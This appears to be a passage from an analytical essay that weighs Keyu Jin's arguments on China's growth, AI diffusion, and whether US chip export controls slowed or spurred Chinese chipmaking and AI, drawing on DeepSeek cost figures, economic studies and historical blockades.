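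Jin largely agrees that demand is the problem. In *Keyu Jin assesses China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (April 2026), she asked why growth was slowing while technology advanced. Part of her answer is that high-end manufacturing was only about 6% of GDP in 2025. A sector of that size growing 14.3% a year adds about 0.9 percentage points to national growth (0.06 × 14.3), which helps but cannot replace the property boom. Jin concludes that only household consumption can now sustain growth on the scale China needs.

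Jin differs from Guo and Xu over whether the present system can fix this. She puts some hope in the new Five-Year Plan, under which she expects rural pensions to rise from around $35 a month to about $140 within five years. Saich (2026), in *Xi doubles down on state-led growth*, judges that the plan largely sidelines consumption. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), published by a congressional commission, similarly says that the plan's policies "Still Favor Supply-Side Growth". The sceptics have the stronger case for now, since larger pensions will take years to arrive and Beijing has promised to rebalance before.

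The April essay also poses a problem for Jin's argument about diffusion. The 6% measures what China earns from making advanced goods, but diffusion is supposed to raise productivity in the other 94% of the economy. If AI were already doing that on a large scale, growth should have picked up more than it has.

### When diffusion would outweigh a lead

The clearest sign would be in total factor productivity, the part of growth that does not come from adding workers or capital. Ding cites an estimate that its growth in China fell from 2.8% in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after. If productivity growth recovered first in the Chinese industries that adopted AI earliest, and was faster there than in American industries using better models, that would be strong evidence for Jin. So far, AI's effect on productivity is hard to find anywhere. Nine in ten of the executives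 Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect at their firms over the past three years, although on average they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three.

A rough formula shows what the comparison depends on:

national gain = share of work done with AI × productivity gain on that work

Suppose, for illustration, that the US uses AI for 20% of its work and gains 10% on that work, while China uses a slightly worse AI for 30% and gains 8%. The US gains 2% overall and China gains 2.4%, so China benefits more because it uses AI more widely.

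The result changes if AI improves quickly. Suppose China's AI is always six months behind, the US uses the newest AI for 20% of its work, and the gain from the newest AI multiplies by some factor each year. To keep level, China needs to use its older AI for the following share of its work.

| Yearly growth in the gain from AI | Six-month-old AI compared with the newest | Share of work China needs |
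|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 91% as useful | 22% |
| 4 times | 50% as useful | 40% |
| 25 times | 20% as useful | 100% |

If progress is slow, a small advantage in adoption makes up for the lag. If it exceeds 25 times a year, no amount of adoption would be enough. The example overstates the leader's advantage, since real companies take years to make use of a new model, but it shows why people who expect different rates of progress disagree about how much diffusion matters.

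AI that does research could push progress towards the bottom of the table, and it could also lengthen the lag, which is the first-to-AGI argument again. Adoption surveys would hardly register it, because a few laboratories using AI to design better AI would add no more to the Census figures than a few other businesses using it for routine work. Such AI might also make skill at diffusion less valuable. Ding cites a Chinese ministry's estimate that the country was short of 5 million AI workers. If AI agents could do those workers' jobs, any country could install the technology quickly.

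Jin's account is still partly persuasive in that case, because many discoveries are worth little until someone manufactures them. An AI might quickly design a better battery, but someone would still have to build the factory to make it, and China has more experience at that than any other country.

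## Whether US chip controls slowed China or spurred it on

Jin thinks American restrictions gave China's chip industry a push that decades of official effort had not. She calls this crisis innovation, meaning technical advances a country or firm makes because someone has cut it off or threatened to. The evidence for this effect is fairly good in Chinese chipmaking but much weaker in Chinese AI, which the 2022 export controls also aimed to hold back.

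### How a cut-off could help

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Jin said that China's chip industry "stalled for 20 years" while the country could import the best chips, because nobody would spend billions to make a worse version. When sanctions cut Chinese companies off from critical parts, both the companies and the state felt their survival was at stake. They invested heavily and capacity grew fast, so the controls, she said, "may have even backfired".

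In a January 2025 interview with the China Academy, reposted by the blog csloh (2025), Jin said that China used to spend about as much on imported chips as on imported oil. Chinese chipmakers now meet much of that chip demand, she said, and can spend the profits on research.

The economics is reasonable. A government or firm that cares only about cost should build its own supply when

chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > cost of building

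Suppose, for illustration, that losing foreign chips would cost China five times as much as building its own chip industry. Building then makes sense once the chance of a cut-off passes 20%. Most Chinese firms probably put the chance far below that until 2018, when Washington briefly barred ZTE from buying American parts. On this reasoning, the threat of a cut-off can be enough to make China build, so the sanctions on ZTE and Huawei may have given it much of its reason to do so before the AI chip controls existed. Lifting the controls would not remove that reason, because Chinese planners would still expect another cut-off.

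Beijing has behaved as if it agrees. The Trump administration moved to allow some chip sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, according to The Cipher Brief. But in January 2026 Beijing told its agents to block imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, according to *Where Are They Now* in the newsletter eyeonchina. In April the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

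Jin has become more confident over time that China can advance despite the controls. In February 2022, she called the sanctions a "wake-up call" and listed China's responses, including plans for ten national research labs and 100 more high-tech industrial parks. That October, she noted that Shenzhen had published a plan for its chip industry a day after the new controls, but she thought techno-nationalism was "unlikely to close the distance with a fast-moving train". By January 2025, she was not sure that export controls had ever worked anywhere. That August, she told Fridman that DeepSeek had shown the gap to be much smaller than expected, though she was sure that parts of the story were hyperbole.

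The 2022 version seems the most careful, because it distinguishes how fast China is advancing from how far it is behind the US. China can speed up and still not catch up, because the US is advancing too.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The $5.6 million figure is for V3, a model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, and comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a separate, much smaller figure for R1, the reasoning model that upset stock markets in January 2025.

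| | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 chips used | 2,048 | 512 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 147,000 |
| Cost at an assumed rent of $2 an hour | $5.576 million | $294,000 |
| Main omission | Earlier research and experiments | Training V3, which R1 started from |

Both figures estimate the rental cost of particular training runs and leave out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, for instance, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives outside estimates for V3 that range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, which supports Jin's point about hyperbole.

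DeepSeek's efficiency was real, though. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with a Llama model from Meta that performed about as well or worse. Training the Llama model took 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as V3, on better chips. Much of the difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 therefore needs far less arithmetic than a model of the same size that uses them all.

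Some of the efficiency was probably crisis innovation. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the October 2022 rules. It calculates about as fast as the chip it replaced but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers got round this by scheduling the work so that most of the data moved while the chips were calculating.

But they were already saving money this way before the controls. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a DeepSeek cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from 2021. Its builders chose a cheaper version of the A100 with slower connections, and wrote software that overlapped communication with calculation. They got about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard system at roughly half the cost.

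DeepSeek also used A100s for early experiments on R1, and Nvidia says it delivered the H800s before Washington restricted those too. So DeepSeek made its famous models with American chips it could still buy. That suggests the early controls had gaps, but it doesn't suggest that losing access to American chips helps Chinese developers.

Washington think tanks quickly disagreed about whether the controls were slowing China or spurring it on. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that they might be speeding up Chinese AI by making engineers use limited computing power more efficiently. A week later, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejected the conclusion that the controls had backfired and should be lifted.

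Events after the launch help RAND's case. In early February 2025, DeepSeek stopped selling developers more credit for its service because it was short of server capacity (Reuters, *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups*, 2025). Sales resumed after nearly three weeks, but The Japan Times (2025) reported that capacity would stay tight during the day. Sudden fame could leave any start-up short of servers, but DeepSeek's chief executive had already said that money was not the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

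A chip shortage also matters for Jin's argument about diffusion. Other companies can run DeepSeek's open-weight models, but only if they have chips, so a shortage slows the spread of AI as well as its invention.

### What China would have done anyway

Judging whether the controls backfired means comparing China's progress with what it would have been without them. China had started its main chip programmes years before the controls. Made in China 2025, a plan to compete in fields including microchips, dates from 2015. By October 2022, on Jin's figures, the government's Big Fund had channelled almost a trillion renminbi (about $137 billion) into semiconductors. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was shipping fairly advanced seven-nanometre chips, and the memory maker YMTC had been on track to supply Apple.

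The state funding therefore came before the AI chip controls. American restrictions probably brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. A Chinese phone maker that could buy the best foreign chip had little reason to try a local one, however much the state spent on the local firm.

The best study of the mechanism concerns an older American rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, examined a 2007 restriction on goods with both civilian and military uses. Officials had planned to restrict 77 categories of product but dropped 18 after a review. This allowed the researchers to compare Chinese firms that had imported restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones:

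effect = change at firms hit by the rule − change at firms that escaped it

The firms hit by the rule raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3% compared with other firms. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled patent applications related to the restricted goods. Jaya Wen, one of the researchers, draws a warning for current policy in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026).

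This is good evidence that crisis innovation happens, but weaker evidence that it closes a gap, because patent applications measure effort better than results. The restricted goods included some semiconductors, and the study covers years when, according to Jin, China's chip industry was stalled. If she is right, a lot of extra patenting did not end the stall. The 2022 controls are also harder to work around, because they restrict both the chips and the tools for making replacements.

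*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that, in the fields Washington restricted, American applications for Chinese patents fell by 12% to 90% compared with those from other foreign countries. Chinese applications in the US fell by 9% to 40% compared with Chinese applications elsewhere. The study suggests that losing the American market gave some Chinese companies less reason to innovate, which is the opposite of Jin's mechanism, though both could be at work in different firms.

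*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links 6.7 million Chinese patents to the countries whose science they probably drew on. More self-reliance would fit Jin's account, but improvements in China's universities alone could also explain it.

The eyeonchina newsletter puts China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at under 10% in 2020 and 41% in 2025. That share can rise even if controls leave China with fewer chips overall. Suppose China would have used 100 foreign chips and 10 of its own without controls, but uses 30 foreign chips and 20 of its own with them. Its self-sufficiency is then 40% instead of 9%. In this example, the controls help China's chipmakers, which double their output, but hurt its AI companies, which have 50 chips instead of 110.

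That may be roughly what has happened. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, China lost access to equipment for the next generation of chips but invested more, while American firms lost sales that fund their research. David Feith, who worked on China policy for Trump, told the Senate in June 2026 that China's best AI chips were "falling further behind" America's, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute. Feith supports the controls, but his claim could be true even if China's chips are improving quickly, as long as America's are improving faster. He is gloomier about China than Jin was in October 2022, when she thought the gap might narrow faster but would probably not close.

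### Renting and smuggling American chips

The years since 2022 are a poor test of Jin's theory because China has not been fully cut off from advanced US chips. Chinese AI companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

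The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. He said Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

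If being cut off made AI companies more innovative in the short run, Moonshot would not expect to slow down. Jin could reply that the controls hurt Chinese companies at first and lead them to develop Chinese chips later. That is plausible, but it means the controls can work for some years before they backfire. Anyone who thinks those years will decide who reaches AGI first would accept the later backfire in exchange for the early slowdown.

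### What earlier blockades did

Jin told Fridman that "blockades don't work". One of her two historical examples was the Continental System, Napoleon's attempt from 1806 to keep British goods out of Europe, which she said indirectly led to the Industrial Revolution in Britain. But the Industrial Revolution began before the blockade. Juhász (2015) records in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* that Britain already had an estimated 18,000 spinning jennies by 1790, compared with France's 900.

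Jin's other example was a sixteenth-century Spanish blockade that supposedly made Portugal build a navy. But Vasco da Gama had reached India by sea in 1498, so Portugal was already a naval power. Jin may have been thinking of the Dutch, who would fit her argument better. They began sailing to Asia themselves in the 1590s, after Spain's king, who by then also ruled Portugal, had repeatedly disrupted their trade with Iberian ports.

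The Continental System did help an industry, but in France. Juhász (2018) compared French regions, which the blockade protected unevenly. British goods still reached southern France by much the same routes, while those bound for the north had to take long and expensive detours. Regions that became better protected from British competition built more mechanised cotton spinning. The advantage lasted, with each extra spindle in 1812 associated with about three more in 1840.

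France, however, imposed the blockade itself. Its spinners gained because their own government kept out a stronger competitor's goods, as Beijing did when it blocked the H200. The finding supports protecting a young industry, which is different from being sanctioned by another country.

Britain had a policy much closer to the chip controls. Until 1843 it banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. The French got hold of blueprints and a few British and Irish engineers, but not the practical knowledge that came with the machines and the people who used them. Juhász treats the ban as one reason France mechanised so slowly.

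Chinese chipmakers are in both French positions at once, because they face less foreign competition, which helps them, but cannot buy the best machines. China's AI companies are more like French weavers, who had to buy their yarn from others. At the start of the blockade, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

In an article by the American Economic Association (2017), Juhász also warned against using the French case to justify protection today. Companies now move technology and people between countries far more easily, so a country may be able to catch up without protection. Export controls are meant to stop that movement, so the French case is somewhat more relevant to chips than to most industries.

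### How quickly leverage wears out

Jin argues more generally that every chokepoint loses its force. She told Fridman that leverage "has a half-life" because the countries and companies it targets look for substitutes, so a second use achieves much less. She applied this to China too, warning that it would lose customers if it used its control of rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets for cars and missiles.

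If leverage really did decay at a steady rate, the formula would be

share left after t years = (1/2)^(t / half-life)

If US leverage had a half-life of five years, 66% of it would remain after three years and 25% after ten. A government that expects AGI within three years would use that leverage now, while one that expects decades of ordinary competition would use it more sparingly. Much of the disagreement between Jin and supporters of the controls could come from different expectations about when AGI will arrive.

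The case of rare earths only partly supports her argument. China cut its export quotas in 2010, and Liu and colleagues cite research showing that this encouraged new supplies and substitutes around the world. But prices then fell, and Molycorp, the main American producer, went bankrupt in 2015.

When China began requiring licences for several rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. Washington soon let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker AI chip, and Lutnick linked the decision to the talks on rare earths. China's second use of rare earths as leverage seems to have worked at least as well as its first, fifteen years earlier. The Asia Society describes the result as a "two-way leverage contest".

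Washington also responded as Jin would have predicted. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, which protects it from the kind of price drop that hurt Molycorp. How long leverage lasts seems to depend less on whether substitutes appear than on whether someone will keep paying for them when the original product is cheap again.

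China is willing to pay for its own chips, so American leverage will probably shrink, though perhaps slowly. Jin told Fridman that efforts to build another TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had been very slow because the work takes so much accumulated skill. She was talking about the US, which can buy all the best tools. China should expect to take even longer because it cannot buy all of them.

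### Why cooperate if pressure works

Jin told Fridman that pressure produces breakthroughs and comfort makes countries "complacent". This creates a tension in her position, because it can lead to conclusions that have little to do with mutual benefit. If she is right, China should perhaps welcome the controls, while an American hawk could favor selling China plenty of chips so that its industry becomes complacent again.

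Jin could reply that pressure can make China more innovative and still leave both countries poorer than cooperation would. She told the China Academy that the world does much better when countries can share technology to some extent, and she told Fridman that making things at home for security is "not efficient", even if governments consider it safer. Suppose the US spends 100 developing a chip and China, unable to buy it, spends another 100 to reproduce it. China gains a capability and some independence, but the world has spent 200 on one invention. With trade, China could have spent its 100 on something new.

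She also seems to regret that rivalry works this way. She told Fridman that countries should not have to drive each other into corners to do something great, "but that is the reality".

Instead of controls, Jin favors competition, which she thinks pushed American chipmakers to improve when Japan overtook them. But by her own account, Chinese chipmakers competed with the best companies in the world for 20 years and stalled. Competition probably works best between close rivals, since a firm that is far behind may give up and its customers can import instead. Her argument is therefore more convincing for electric cars and AI models, where the two countries are fairly close, than for the advanced chips that Washington restricts.
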